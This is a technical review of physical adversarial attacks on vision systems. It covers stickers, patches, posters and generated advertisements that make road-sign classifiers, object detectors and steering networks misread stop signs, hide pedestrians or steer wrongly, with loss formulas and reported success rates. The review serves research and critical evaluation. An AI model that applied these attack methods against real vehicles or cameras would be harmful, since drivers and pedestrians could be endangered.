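A perturbation in an image file can cover every pixel, but on a street the attacker can alter a road sign and not the sky behind it (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*). Distance, angle, light, weather and dirt also alter the image, a camera may not register very faint changes, and printers reproduce colours inaccurately (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*).

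Distance alone can erase most of a fine pattern. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels films a stop sign 76 cm high. The sign is 76 pixels high in the image from 10 metres away, but only 25 from 30 metres, where each pixel covers a 3 cm square of the sign. If the perturbation is a checkerboard of 1 cm squares, alternately lightened and darkened by the same amount, each pixel averages five squares of one kind and four of the other, which leaves only a ninth of the perturbation's strength.

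### The 2017 dispute over moving cameras

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues found that a classifier still misread many adversarial images after they printed them and photographed the prints with a phone. They did not vary the camera's distance or angle. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that such attacks would fail against a moving car, because it sees a sign from many distances and angles and would read it correctly in most frames.

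The researchers perturbed cropped photographs of stop signs with three standard gradient and optimisation attacks, allowing much larger changes than usual. The target was YOLO, which finds and labels objects in a scene. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to viewing a full-sized sign from a few metres away. They mainly measured the destruction rate, the share of attacks successful on the image file that failed on the photographed print. For the iterated gradient sign attack, it rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres.

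Lu and colleagues also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the prints. In one run it labelled a perturbed sign "sports ball" in two frames and read it correctly in all the others. They concluded that a car taking a majority vote over successive frames would ignore errors like these.

The test with A4 prints is weaker evidence than the destruction rates suggest. At 1.5 metres, YOLO found only 28% of the clean prints, so its finding 27% of the attacked ones is little evidence about the attack. The destruction rates also count only signs that the detector had found before the attack, and it had found just 30% of the clean full photographs and 11% of the cropped ones. Fast gradient sign patterns made against a sign classifier, however, worked better from further away. At 1.5 metres, the classifier recognised 7% of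 the attacked prints and 30% of the clean ones. Lu and colleagues thought that these patterns were coarser and so easier to see at a distance.

None of the attacks they tried was designed to work from more than one distance, and they left open whether anyone could build one that was. OpenAI answered on 17 July, five days after the objection appeared, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*.

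Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreed that ordinary attacks are fragile. He perturbed a picture of a tabby cat so that Inception v3 labelled it a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the correct label. When he optimised the picture over random scales, rotations and shifts, it fooled the classifier under all of them.

### Averaging over views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned this idea into a general method, Expectation Over Transformation. Let $T$ be a distribution of changes that the image may undergo, such as a zoom combined with a rotation and a change in brightness, and let $y^*$ be the class the attacker wants. The attack looks for the image $x'$ that maximises

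$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^*\mid t(x')\big)-\lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big].$$

The first term rewards a high value for the target class after the change $t$. The second penalises visible differences from the original, measured in LAB, a colour space where distances roughly match the differences people perceive. The program cannot try every possible change, so at each gradient step it averages over a new random sample of them.

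Suppose there are ten equally likely views. One pattern gives the target class a value of 0.99 in one view and 0.01 in the other nine, which is roughly how Lu and colleagues expected an attacked sign to behave. The average logarithm of these values is about $-4.1$. Another pattern gives the target class 0.6 in every view, for an average logarithm of about $-0.5$. An ordinary attack computed for the favourable view would produce the first pattern. Averaging over all ten views would favour the second, and the target class would also win a majority vote across them.

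Athalye and colleagues made adversarial versions of 1,000 photographs and tested each in simulation under 1,000 random changes. On average, Inception v3 assigned the attacker's chosen class 96.4% of the time. They extended the method to solid objects by simulating different views with a 3D renderer, and printed two objects in plastic. The classifier labelled a turtle as "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints, as some other wrong class in 16 and as "turtle" in 2. It labelled a baseball as "espresso" in 59 photographs and classified it correctly in 10.

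They also found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation. Wang, Yao and colleagues list the ranges in common use as rotations of up to 15 degrees either way and sizes from 0.25 to 1.25 times the original. That fivefold change in size corresponds to driving from 50 metres away to 10. An attack that has to work throughout such an approach will rarely be invisible, so most attacks on road signs are visible but look like something harmless.

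### Masks and printable colours

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, trained a single patch on random photographs, placing it at random positions, sizes and rotations so that it did not depend on any particular scene. They printed it and laid it on a table beside a banana. VGG-16, one of the networks they had trained against, changed its answer from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. The patch also worked against a phone app they had not trained on, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They suggested this might be because they had not corrected for the printer.

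Sharif and colleagues had introduced such a correction in 2016 for printed spectacle frames that fool face recognition. Their non-printability score compares each colour $\hat p$ used in the pattern with a list $P$ of colours that the printer can produce:

$$\mathrm{NPS}=\sum_{\hat p}\ \prod_{p'\in P}|\hat p-p'|.$$

The formula multiplies the distances, so a colour that matches any entry on the list scores zero. If a printer can make only three greys, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a pattern value of 0.5 scores zero, 0.7 scores $0.6\times0.2\times0.2=0.024$, and pure white (1.0) scores $0.9\times0.5\times0.1=0.045$. Adding this score to the attack's loss pushes every colour towards one that the printer can reproduce.

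Eykholt and colleagues combined the mask, the averaging and the printability score in an attack called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda\|M\odot\delta\|_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\odot\delta)),\,y^*\big).$$

The mask $M$ confines the perturbation to part of the sign, $J$ is the classifier's loss for the target class $y^*$, and each $x_i$ is one view of the sign. $T_i$ turns and scales the perturbation to match the sign in that view. The views include simulated changes as well as real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different lighting, because Eykholt and colleagues thought that simulation alone would miss some physical effects.

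The mask was chosen in two steps. The first step let the perturbation cover the whole sign under an $L_1$ penalty, which concentrated the changes in the few areas where the classifier is most sensitive. The second step placed masks shaped like graffiti or abstract art over those areas and computed the perturbation again. Drivers are used to vandalised signs and would probably ignore the result.

Eykholt and colleagues attacked two small classifiers that they had trained themselves. LISA-CNN recognises 17 American signs and is 91% accurate. GTSRB-CNN recognises German signs, plus the American stop sign, and is 95.7% accurate. They photographed the altered stop signs from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. For the drive-by tests, they filmed from a car travelling at up to 20 miles per hour, starting about 250 feet away, and classified every tenth frame. The attack success rates include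 only views in which the classifier read a clean sign correctly.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier and wrong class | Fixed positions | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN, "speed limit 45" | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN, "speed limit 45" | 66.7% | no result given |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | LISA-CNN, "speed limit 45" | 100% | 84.8% |
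| Stickers resembling abstract art | GTSRB-CNN, "speed limit 80" | 80% | 87.5% |

These success rates are high for an attack that uses only a few stickers, but each fixed-position figure comes from 15 photographs, and some attacks succeeded by a small margin. From 5 feet away at an angle of 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the sign with art stickers a score of 0.37 for "speed limit 45" and 0.31 for "stop". Eykholt and colleagues also cropped each photograph to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they cropped at random, keeping most or all of the sign in view, the targeted success rate for the art stickers fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still gave a wrong answer of some kind 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

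### From cropped signs to whole scenes

Lu and colleagues returned to the subject in October 2017, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran YOLO and another detector, Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos from the RP2 experiments, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. They argued that the cropping explained the difference. A sign cropped to its edges and resized to 32 by 32 pixels looks much the same from any distance, but a detector has to locate the sign. Its boxes are never exact, so the pattern's position within them varies slightly, and the detector can also use the surroundings as evidence.

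This was a fair criticism of what the RP2 experiments had proved about cars. It also relied on a transfer test, since Eykholt and colleagues had not designed those signs to fool a detector. Two months later Lu's own group designed signs that did, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) reports that Faster R-CNN still located the altered stop sign but labelled it as something else, such as a vase. The attack transferred to YOLO, but it needed large, visible changes to the sign.

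In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) also adapted their RP2 method, to attack YOLO v2. This detector divides the picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes in each. To hide a stop sign, an attacker has to push its probability below the detection threshold in all 1,805 boxes. The attack therefore minimises a loss equal to the highest "stop sign" probability in any box.

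Early versions of the attack failed when the sign moved to another part of the picture, so later versions placed and rotated the sign at random in each round. They also penalized total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, instead of the size of the perturbation. This gave smoother patterns that worked from further away, as expected from the checkerboard example.

They filmed each sign from 30 feet away until it left the frame, and counted the share of frames in which the detector did not report a stop sign. The attacks were not optimised against Faster R-CNN, so its column measures how well they transfer to another detector.

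| Hiding attack | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Two stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

The attack on YOLO v2 would survive a majority vote even outdoors, so the objection from July 2017 no longer holds for a detector that the attacker can inspect. It still holds for the transferred attack, because Faster R-CNN found the sign in most outdoor frames, even though the version tested reports only objects with at least 80% confidence, which makes a miss more likely. The results also include no miss rate for an unaltered sign, so the detector may have missed the sign in some frames even without the attack. The range was also short, since a car at 20 miles per hour covers 30 feet in about one second.

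In an appearing attack, stickers on a cupboard and an office wall made YOLO v2 detect stop signs that weren't there in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. *ShapeShifter* (2018), by another group, applied averaging over views directly to Faster R-CNN. In drive-by tests, the detector consistently classified the altered stop signs as the objects the attackers had chosen.

### PS-GAN: stickers that look like scribbles

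All these attacks optimise one pattern at a time and control its appearance with a mask or a penalty. In *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a GAN to turn an ordinary drawing into an adversarial patch that still looks like the drawing. The attacker chooses the drawing, called the seed patch. For road signs, the researchers used scribbles from QuickDraw, a public collection of quick sketches, because people scribble on signs.

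The generator is a U-Net. Four layers shrink the 16-by-16-pixel seed patch while extracting increasingly abstract features, and four more expand it back to full size. Direct connections carry fine detail from the first four layers to the last four, so the output can keep the lines of the original sketch. In the formulas, the generator's only input is the seed patch, and the road sign affects it only through the training losses.

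The position of the patch comes from an attention map, computed by a method called Grad-CAM. Inside a convolutional network, each filter produces a grid $A^k$ that records where in the picture its feature occurs. The program averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, which measures how much the feature matters to that class. It then combines the grids as

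$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big),$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The highest values mark the parts of the sign that contribute most to the answer, and the patch goes there. To check this, Liu and colleagues fixed the patch at each of 64 positions in turn and measured how much distortion the attack needed to succeed half the time. The positions that needed least distortion matched the attention map.

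With $\delta$ as the seed patch and $\tilde x$ as the sign with the generated patch on it, the training objective is

$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathcal L_{\text{GAN}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|G(\delta)-\delta\|_2+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\log P_F(\tilde x).$$

The first term is the usual GAN loss, in which the discriminator compares the patched sign with the original. The second keeps the patch close to the sketch. In the third, $P_F(\tilde x)$ is the target model's value for the correct class, so training pushes the generator to lower it. Unlike AdvGAN's fooling loss, this term has no minimum. Each halving of $P_F$ lowers the total by another 0.69 when $\gamma=1$, so only the other two terms keep the generator from distorting the patch further.

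In each round, the program pairs every patch in a batch with every sign in a batch, updates the discriminator several times and then updates the generator once. The objective does not include a printability score or simulated changes of view.

Liu and colleagues scaled the images from GTSRB, the German road sign dataset, to 128 by 128 pixels, so a patch covers 256 of 16,384 pixels, or about 1.5%. Their main target was a publicly available sign classifier by Yadav. The classifier's accuracy fell as they let the patch differ more from the sketch.

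| Patch on the sign | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.5% |
| Seed sketch, unaltered | 85.6% |
| Generated, least distortion | 12.5% |
| Generated, more distortion | 10.9% |
| Generated, more again | 7.8% |
| Generated, most distortion | 1.5% |

The sketch alone lowered accuracy by only about four points, so on road signs most of the damage comes from the generator's changes and not from the area the patch covers. Unaltered patches did more harm on ImageNet photographs, where pictures of fruit and baseballs lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 67.6%. The generated patches lowered it to 25.0%.

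PS-GAN was stronger than its rivals only when its patches did not have to look much like the sketch. Brown and colleagues' patches reduced the sign classifier's accuracy to 4.7%, and a similar method called LaVAN reduced it to 3.1%. The PS-GAN patches that matched the sketch most closely reduced it only to 12.5%, so making the patches look natural weakened the attack. Liu and colleagues included pictures of the patches but did not test whether viewers found them natural. They also did not train a version without the discriminator, so their experiments do not show how much of the natural look comes from the GAN and how much from the penalty for departing from the sketch.

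For the black-box test, Liu and colleagues made patches against each of seven sign classifiers and tried them on all seven. Accuracy under transferred patches ranged from 1.6% to 37.5%. Some transferred patches lowered a classifier's accuracy more than patches made for it. Yadav's classifier, for example, kept 12.5% accuracy against patches made for it but only 1.6% against patches made for VGG-16, which Liu and colleagues attributed to VGG-16 being a larger and more capable network. However, all seven classifiers were trained on the same dataset of German signs, which makes transfer easier than it would be against a classifier trained on a carmaker's private data.

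The tests may also have used fewer images than it seems. Liu and colleagues report using 640 random inputs for the transfer test, but 47 of its 49 accuracy figures match multiples of 1/64, allowing for rounding, and so do the four figures for generated patches in the table above. If each figure comes from 64 images, an accuracy of 1.5% means that the classifier read one sign correctly, and the lead over LaVAN is one image.

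Liu and colleagues tested printed patches on one real "speed limit 20" sign. They first photographed the sign without patches from 1, 3 and 5 metres and at angles of up to 30 degrees, and the classifier was right 86.7% of the time. They then printed four patches that started as sketches of an aircraft carrier, stuck them on the sign and took the photographs again with a phone. Accuracy fell to 17.2% on average.

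The patches still worked when printed, although the training included no simulated views. This is probably in part because the GTSRB pictures are photographs of real signs, from 15 to 250 pixels across, so the training already averaged over some variation. But 5 metres is very close. From 30 metres, the 76 cm sign in the earlier example is 25 pixels high and a patch an eighth as wide is about three pixels across, so little of a generated scribble would be left.

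### PhysGAN: one advertisement for a whole approach

*PhysGAN* (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2020) attacks a network that takes video from a car's camera and outputs a steering angle. The network does not assign classes, so the adversarial examples are adversarial in a looser sense than misclassified images. They are meant to make the angle as wrong as possible for as many frames as possible, while looking to a person like an ordinary roadside advertisement.

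They call the main difficulty the "one-to-many" challenge. One printed sign has to mislead the network in every frame of an approach, although its size, shape and surroundings change continually. They therefore trained on slices of 20 consecutive frames, in these steps:

1. The convolutional layers of the steering network itself, which serve as the encoder, turn the video slice into a vector of features.
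2. The generator turns this vector into a picture of a roadside sign.
3. The discriminator compares that picture with the original sign and pushes the generator to imitate it.
4. The program finds the sign's four corners in each frame and maps the generated picture onto that quadrilateral, so that the sign appears in correct perspective all the way through.
5. The steering network processes the altered slice, and the error in its angles goes back to the generator as a training signal.

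Perspective mapping does the work that random zooms and rotations do in Expectation Over Transformation, but with the views from a real drive. The fooling loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ADV}}=\beta\exp\Big(-\tfrac1\beta\,\ell\big(f(X),f(X')\big)\Big),$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are the original and altered slices and $\ell$ measures the difference between the network's two sets of angles. The loss is highest when the angles are the same and approaches zero as they move apart. With $\beta=10$, for example, a difference of 0 gives a loss of 10, a difference of 10 gives 3.7 and a difference of 50 gives 0.07. Once the error is large, increasing it gains almost nothing, and the generator can concentrate on making the sign look right.

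Kong and colleagues tested Nvidia's Dave-2 steering network and two others, Cg23 and Rambo, from a public contest run by the online school Udacity, adapting all three to take 20-frame slices. In seven short scenes from driving datasets, they replaced a roadside sign with a McDonald's or Apple Watch advertisement, because the real signs were too blurred to judge whether the generated copies looked natural.

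The best-known figures from these experiments are errors of 21.85 degrees in the digital tests and 19.17 degrees in the physical ones. The introduction to *PhysGAN* describes both as averages, but the detailed results list them as the largest error in a single frame. In the digital tests, the root mean square error over a scene ranged from 6.5 to 12.2 degrees. The original advertisements and random noise produced errors of at most 2.6 degrees.

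A fast gradient sign attack on the whole image, including the sky, caused errors of 9.5 to 14.7 degrees, usually larger than PhysGAN's. When Kong and colleagues restricted the same method to the sign and computed it from the middle frame, the errors fell to between 1.8 and 7.8 degrees. Much of a digital attack's effect therefore comes from pixels that an attacker can't change on a real road.

For the physical test, they filmed a car approaching a real advertising board at 10 miles per hour from 70 feet away. They used this footage to train the steering network and then PhysGAN. They pasted the generated advertisement on the same board and filmed the approach again at 20 miles per hour. The table gives the root-mean-square error, followed by the largest error in a single frame, both in degrees.

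| Steering network | PhysGAN | RP2, adapted to steering | Original sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2 | 8.6; 13.6 | 4.8; 6.5 | 1.5; 1.6 |
| Cg23 | 10.0; 14.6 | 5.0; 7.9 | 1.5; 1.7 |
| Rambo | 9.4; 17.6 | 5.7; 7.5 | 1.8; 2.5 |

The error grew as the sign filled more of the picture. With the McDonald's advertisement, Dave-2's average error was 1.3 degrees over the first ten frames and 8.3 over the last ten. The 19.17-degree error comes from the final frame. Averaged over all 20 frames, the error was 4.8 degrees for McDonald's and 7.2 for Apple Watch. These are probably steering-wheel angles, which is what the Udacity data contain, and the front wheels turn by only a fraction of that angle.

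Random noise also had little effect, although the figures reported for it contain a mistake. For Dave-2 in the physical test, the mean squared error is 2.48, so at least one frame must be off by 1.57 degrees or more, but the largest error listed is 1.02.

PhysGAN caused roughly twice as much error as RP2. Kong and colleagues describe RP2 as computing a perturbation for a single scene, but the original method averages over many views. If they left the averaging out, the comparison favours PhysGAN. They also did not test plain optimisation over the same 20 frames, so the advantage could come from the video slices and perspective mapping instead of the GAN.

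In the final experiment, an online driving test, a person drove at 5 miles per hour and turned the wheel once a second to follow the error calculated for Dave-2. With the PhysGAN advertisement, the car drifted 1.5 metres from its path and reached the kerb in 10 seconds. It did not reach the kerb in the other three runs, where it drifted 1.09 metres with RP2, 0.47 with the original sign and 0.29 with random noise. The test shows that errors of this size could add up to a dangerous drift, but not what a car would do if its own software were steering and could use later camera images to correct the drift.

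### Few scenes, old networks and an open target

PS-GAN's printed test used one sign, and PhysGAN's physical test used one type of board on a straight lane. PhysGAN also needed footage of the exact approach it attacked, and Kong and colleagues trained the steering network on footage of that same approach. One advertisement might have less effect on a network trained on thousands of roads. Both groups used fairly small or old networks, and Yadav's classifier has the same design as the GTSRB-CNN in the RP2 experiments. Pavlitska and colleagues found that groups throughout road-sign research kept reusing the same baseline models, and that few went beyond stationary tests to drive past a sign.

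Both methods also need the target network's gradients during training. PS-GAN can then produce a new patch in about 0.1 seconds without access to the target, compared with about a minute for Brown and colleagues' method or LaVAN. PhysGAN's encoder consists of layers from the steering network, so the attacker still has to run that part of the network on new footage to design a sign for a new stretch of road.

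## Can a patch look like an ordinary object and still deceive a detector?

An attacker can make a patch look like a dog, a flower or a piece of street art and still cause a detector to miss a person or report a road sign that isn't there. These natural-looking patches are usually less effective than patches of coloured noise, or have to be larger to work as well. The best-known method takes a GAN that has already learned to generate natural pictures and searches its possible outputs for one that causes the detector to make mistakes.

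### Hiding an object and changing its label

A classifier gives a whole picture one label, while a detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a class and a score. A single frame from a car's camera can produce boxes for a dozen cars, pedestrians and signs. One-stage detectors such as YOLO predict boxes and classes in a single pass, as Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, whereas two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then classify each one.

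For each candidate box, YOLO computes an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object, and a probability for each class. Suppose a box around a pedestrian has an objectness of 0.9 and a probability of 0.8 for "person". The product is 0.72, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 reports a person. If a patch only changes the class, so that "dog" gets the 0.8, the detector still reports an object in the same place, and a car could still brake for it. If the patch instead lowers the objectness to 0.2, the product falls to 0.16 and the detector reports nothing.

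An attack that hides an object has to push the score of every box around it below the detection threshold, as in Eykholt and colleagues' attack on YOLO v2, whereas an attack that makes a false object appear needs only one box above the threshold.

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) compares ways of using a patch to hide the person carrying it. Minimising the objectness score reduced detection more than minimising the class score.

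### Searching a finished GAN for a dog

Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, took the generator BigGAN, which other researchers had trained on ImageNet photographs, and froze its weights. They set its class to "dog" and drew a random latent code of 120 numbers. A program pasted the resulting picture onto the clothes of people in street photographs and ran the detector. It then passed the gradient back through the detector and the generator to the code, which was the only thing that changed. The detection loss is

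$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\big[D^{\,j}_{\text{obj}}(I'_i)\,D^{\,j}_{\text{cls}}(I'_i)\big],$$

where $I'_i$ is the $i$-th patched photograph in a batch of $N$, and the two factors are the objectness and the "person" probability of box $j$. As in the YOLO v2 attack, the maximum directs each step at the most confident box. A second, smaller term penalises total variation.

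The search adjusts 120 numbers, while an attack on the pixels of the same 128-by-128 picture would adjust 49,152. This restriction keeps the result close to a picture of a dog but also limits how effective the attack can be.

Hu and colleagues measured the patches' effect with average precision (AP), which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its reports are correct. They treated each detector's own output on the unpatched photographs as correct, so AP without a patch is 100%. The table gives AP for people, and a lower AP means a stronger attack.

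| Detector | Plain grey square | Dog patch made for this detector | Noise-like patch from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.7% | 12.1% | 2.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 74.2% | 34.9% | 22.5% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 67.5% | 10.0% | 8.7% |
| YOLOv4 | 66.5% | 22.6% | 12.9% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.7% | 8.7% | 3.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.5% | 42.5% | 39.4% |

The noise-like patch from *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* was stronger in every row, even though each dog patch was made for the detector it was tested on. Covering part of a person's clothes lowers AP whatever the pattern, and a grey square lowered it by 26 to 38 points. Dog patches made for one of the five YOLO detectors left Faster R-CNN with an AP between 52.5% and 61.8%, compared with 61.5% for a grey square, so these patches transferred weakly or not at all.

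The physical test used a T-shirt printed with the patch made for YOLOv4-tiny, at 40 by 30 cm. The wearer stood beside someone in an ordinary shirt, about two metres from the camera, and both moved a step in each direction. The detector found the person in the ordinary shirt in every frame. It found the patch wearer in 24% of frames in a laboratory and a living room, 38% in a hallway, and 43% to 44% outdoors.

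These are large effects, but the distance was short, the detector was small and the attackers had full access to it, and nobody wore a shirt with an ordinary picture of a dog as a control. The digital tests also suggest that the method has limited ability to adapt to changes in the patch's appearance. When Hu and colleagues applied rotations, shifts, creases, blur and partial covering all at once, AP was 63.4% for a patch trained without these changes and 60.4% for one trained with them, both close to the grey square's 64.7%. They suspected that the GAN's latent space was too limited to contain a patch that withstands every change.

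### Flowers that change the label

Doan, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, used a similar search against classifiers. They trained a GAN on 945 pictures of flowers from the web. Their program draws a random code, generates a flower from it, cuts away the background and pastes the flower into the lower right corner of each photograph in a batch. It then adjusts the code to raise the classifier's score for the attacker's chosen class and lower its score for the true class. If 20 small adjustments don't produce a flower that fools the classifier on enough of the photographs, the program starts again from another code.

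One flower found using 100 photographs made the network WideResNet50 classify 94.2% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images as "pineapple". Three other flowers, with other target classes or networks, did about as well. Covering up part of the image does not fully explain this, because random flowers of about the largest size used in the attack raised the error rate on 1,000 images only from 21.1% to 30.5%, counting any wrong label as an error. On German road signs, the best flowers caused misclassification up to 95.75% of the time, compared with 20.7% for patches of random colour.

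Doan and colleagues also printed flowers, placed them beside objects and people, and filmed the scenes with a phone. The networks classified more than 90% of frames as the attacker's chosen class. These tests covered everyday objects and face recognition, not road signs.

The flowers filled 10% to 20% of the picture. On a 76 cm sign that fills the classifier's input, a square patch of that size would be 24 to 34 cm wide. The results do not carry over directly to detectors, which Doan and colleagues did not attack. A flower in the corner can change a picture's single label, but a detector labels each box separately, so the flower would have to affect boxes it does not touch.

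### Hiding objects beside the patch

In *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022) tested this harder task by placing one patch at a fixed position in a picture and trying to make YOLOv3 miss every object, including those the patch did not cover. The pictures came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and all tests were digital.

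They started with ordinary noise patches on one street scene of 416 by 416 pixels. A patch 100 pixels wide removed every detection. One 80 pixels wide did so only with a high learning rate, and one 60 pixels wide failed to remove one box even after 100,000 rounds. They describe the 80-pixel patch as 3% of the picture, but it covers 3.7%.

Training a GAN and a patch together, as in PhysGAN and PS-GAN, worked less well. The experiments used DCGAN, an early and fairly small image generator, and 1,385 flower pictures. In one version, the patches neither looked like flowers nor affected nearby boxes. Updating the generator twice per round gave recognisable flowers but a weaker attack than noise. A third version suppressed more boxes, but its patches no longer looked like flowers. Realism and attack strength seemed to conflict.

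A pretrained GAN produced better images. Its patches tended to turn dark or completely black as the search went on, but randomly changing brightness and contrast during training largely prevented this. BigGAN then produced convincing images of daisies that also hid nearby cyclists and cars from the detector.

They finally trained single patches on 1,101 pictures and tested them on 45 others. The figures for people are more informative than mean AP over all classes, because a plain black square reduced mean AP from 43.8% to 4.2% and no other patch got it below 3.4%.

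| Patch | AP for people |
|---|---|
| None | 80.3% |
| Black square | 55.2% |
| GAN and patch trained together | 46.0% |
| DCGAN trained beforehand | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues' method, with a daisy | 40.4% |
| BigGAN trained beforehand, three patches | 32.0% to 41.8% |
| Noise | 28.4% |

The best BigGAN patch came within four points of noise, which supports the conclusion that a pretrained GAN can keep similar performance. The other pretrained patches were 11 to 13 points behind. Size complicates the comparison, since the BigGAN patches were trained at 128 by 128 pixels and the DCGAN patches at 64 by 64, a quarter of the area. With 45 test pictures, small differences between methods mean little.

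### How to measure realism against strength

Hu and colleagues controlled the trade-off between how natural a patch looks and how well it hides people by limiting every entry of the latent code to the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$. The generator was trained on codes near zero and produces less realistic images for codes far from it. The team made five patches with different limits and asked ten people to rank them. Patches with larger codes looked less natural but hid people from the detector better. The default limit of $\tau=50$ is very loose, since nearly all entries in a normal random code lie between $-3$ and 3.

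Their explanation for the trade-off is that detectors train on huge numbers of natural pictures and learn to ignore common variations in them. The more natural a patch looks, the closer it is to something the detector already handles well.

Human ratings are the most direct measure of realism. When Hu and colleagues asked 24 people which patches looked natural, 66.7% voted for one GAN patch and 75.0% for another, while 8.3% voted for the noise-like patch from 2019. In a separate comparison, a real photograph of a dog got 100% and a generated one 62.5%. In Doan and colleagues' survey of 250 people, their flower patches got 90.0%, Brown and colleagues' patches 12.0% and LaVAN's 0.4%.

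In these surveys, people judged the patch on its own. A picture of a dog can look natural in a frame but very strange in the middle of a stop sign. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that flower patches will not suit every scene. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023) criticises the field for testing realism inconsistently. It introduces a set of driving scenes with human ratings and records of where people looked.

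The strength of a patch attack is usually measured by its success rate at a fixed patch size. Doan and colleagues' flower patches had to cover about 10% of the image to work well. When they let the attack change the generator's weights as well as the latent code, the patches no longer looked natural, but patches covering only 2% of the image produced the chosen class 98.1% of the time, compared with 74.1% for LaVAN. Both figures come from the setting that accepted low-confidence predictions.

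Success rates can be compared fairly only when the attacks have the same goal. *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (Bai, Luo and Zhao, 2021) reports 99.58% success with patches that cover less than 2% of the picture and blend into it. But Bai, Luo and Zhao trained a separate series of GANs for each photograph, put the patch where the classifier was most sensitive, and counted any wrong answer as a success. Doan and colleagues' flower patches had to force one particular answer on thousands of unseen pictures.

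How well a patch works also depends on the detector. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark of hiding attacks, which covers 13 ways of making patches, the average AP (average precision) for detecting people under attack ranged from 4.6% for Deformable DETR, a transformer, to 65.1% for YOLOv7. In their photographs of 30 kinds of printed patch, AP rose from 60% at the shortest distance to 85% at nine metres.

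### DiffSign: street art that a detector reads as a stop sign

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, present DiffSign, an appearing attack. It produces a poster that should look like graffiti or a logo to people and like a particular road sign to a detector. Instead of a GAN, it uses Stable Diffusion 2.1, a diffusion model that draws pictures from text descriptions. It works in these steps:

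1. The attacker describes the target sign but replaces the detail that people rely on. A stop sign might have a painted ghost where the word should be.
2. The diffusion model draws the picture. If the detector YOLOv5 already finds the target sign in it, the program crops out that part, changes its size and angle, and pastes it into a photograph.
3. One loss raises YOLOv5's score for the target sign. It counts only the boxes that overlap the pasted picture most, so the attack does not waste effort on the background.
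4. A second loss uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, to keep the ghost in the picture and the word "STOP" out of it.
5. The program passes the gradient back to the model's starting noise and to its representation of an empty prompt. The diffusion model's weights stay fixed.

This is the same idea as Hu and colleagues' search, with a different generator and a different goal.

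Ma and colleagues printed 60 cm posters and filmed them outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres. The detector reported the false sign in 83.3% of frames overall. For the fake stop sign, the success rate was 85.4% in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. For a fake 5 km/h limit, it was at least 96.6% in all three conditions. The fake stop sign also fooled six detectors not used to train the attack, with average success rates from 64% on YOLOv4 to 100% on Faster R-CNN. The researchers then drove two production cars past posters, ten times per scenario, and the cars' displays showed the false sign in 97% of runs overall.

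The distance at which an attack started to work strongly affected whether the car stopped. In a driving simulator, the car stopped for the DiffSign poster in all ten runs and never stopped for the earlier attacks. One of these, SIB, which optimises pixels directly, started to work only when the car was about 15 metres away, too late to affect its decision.

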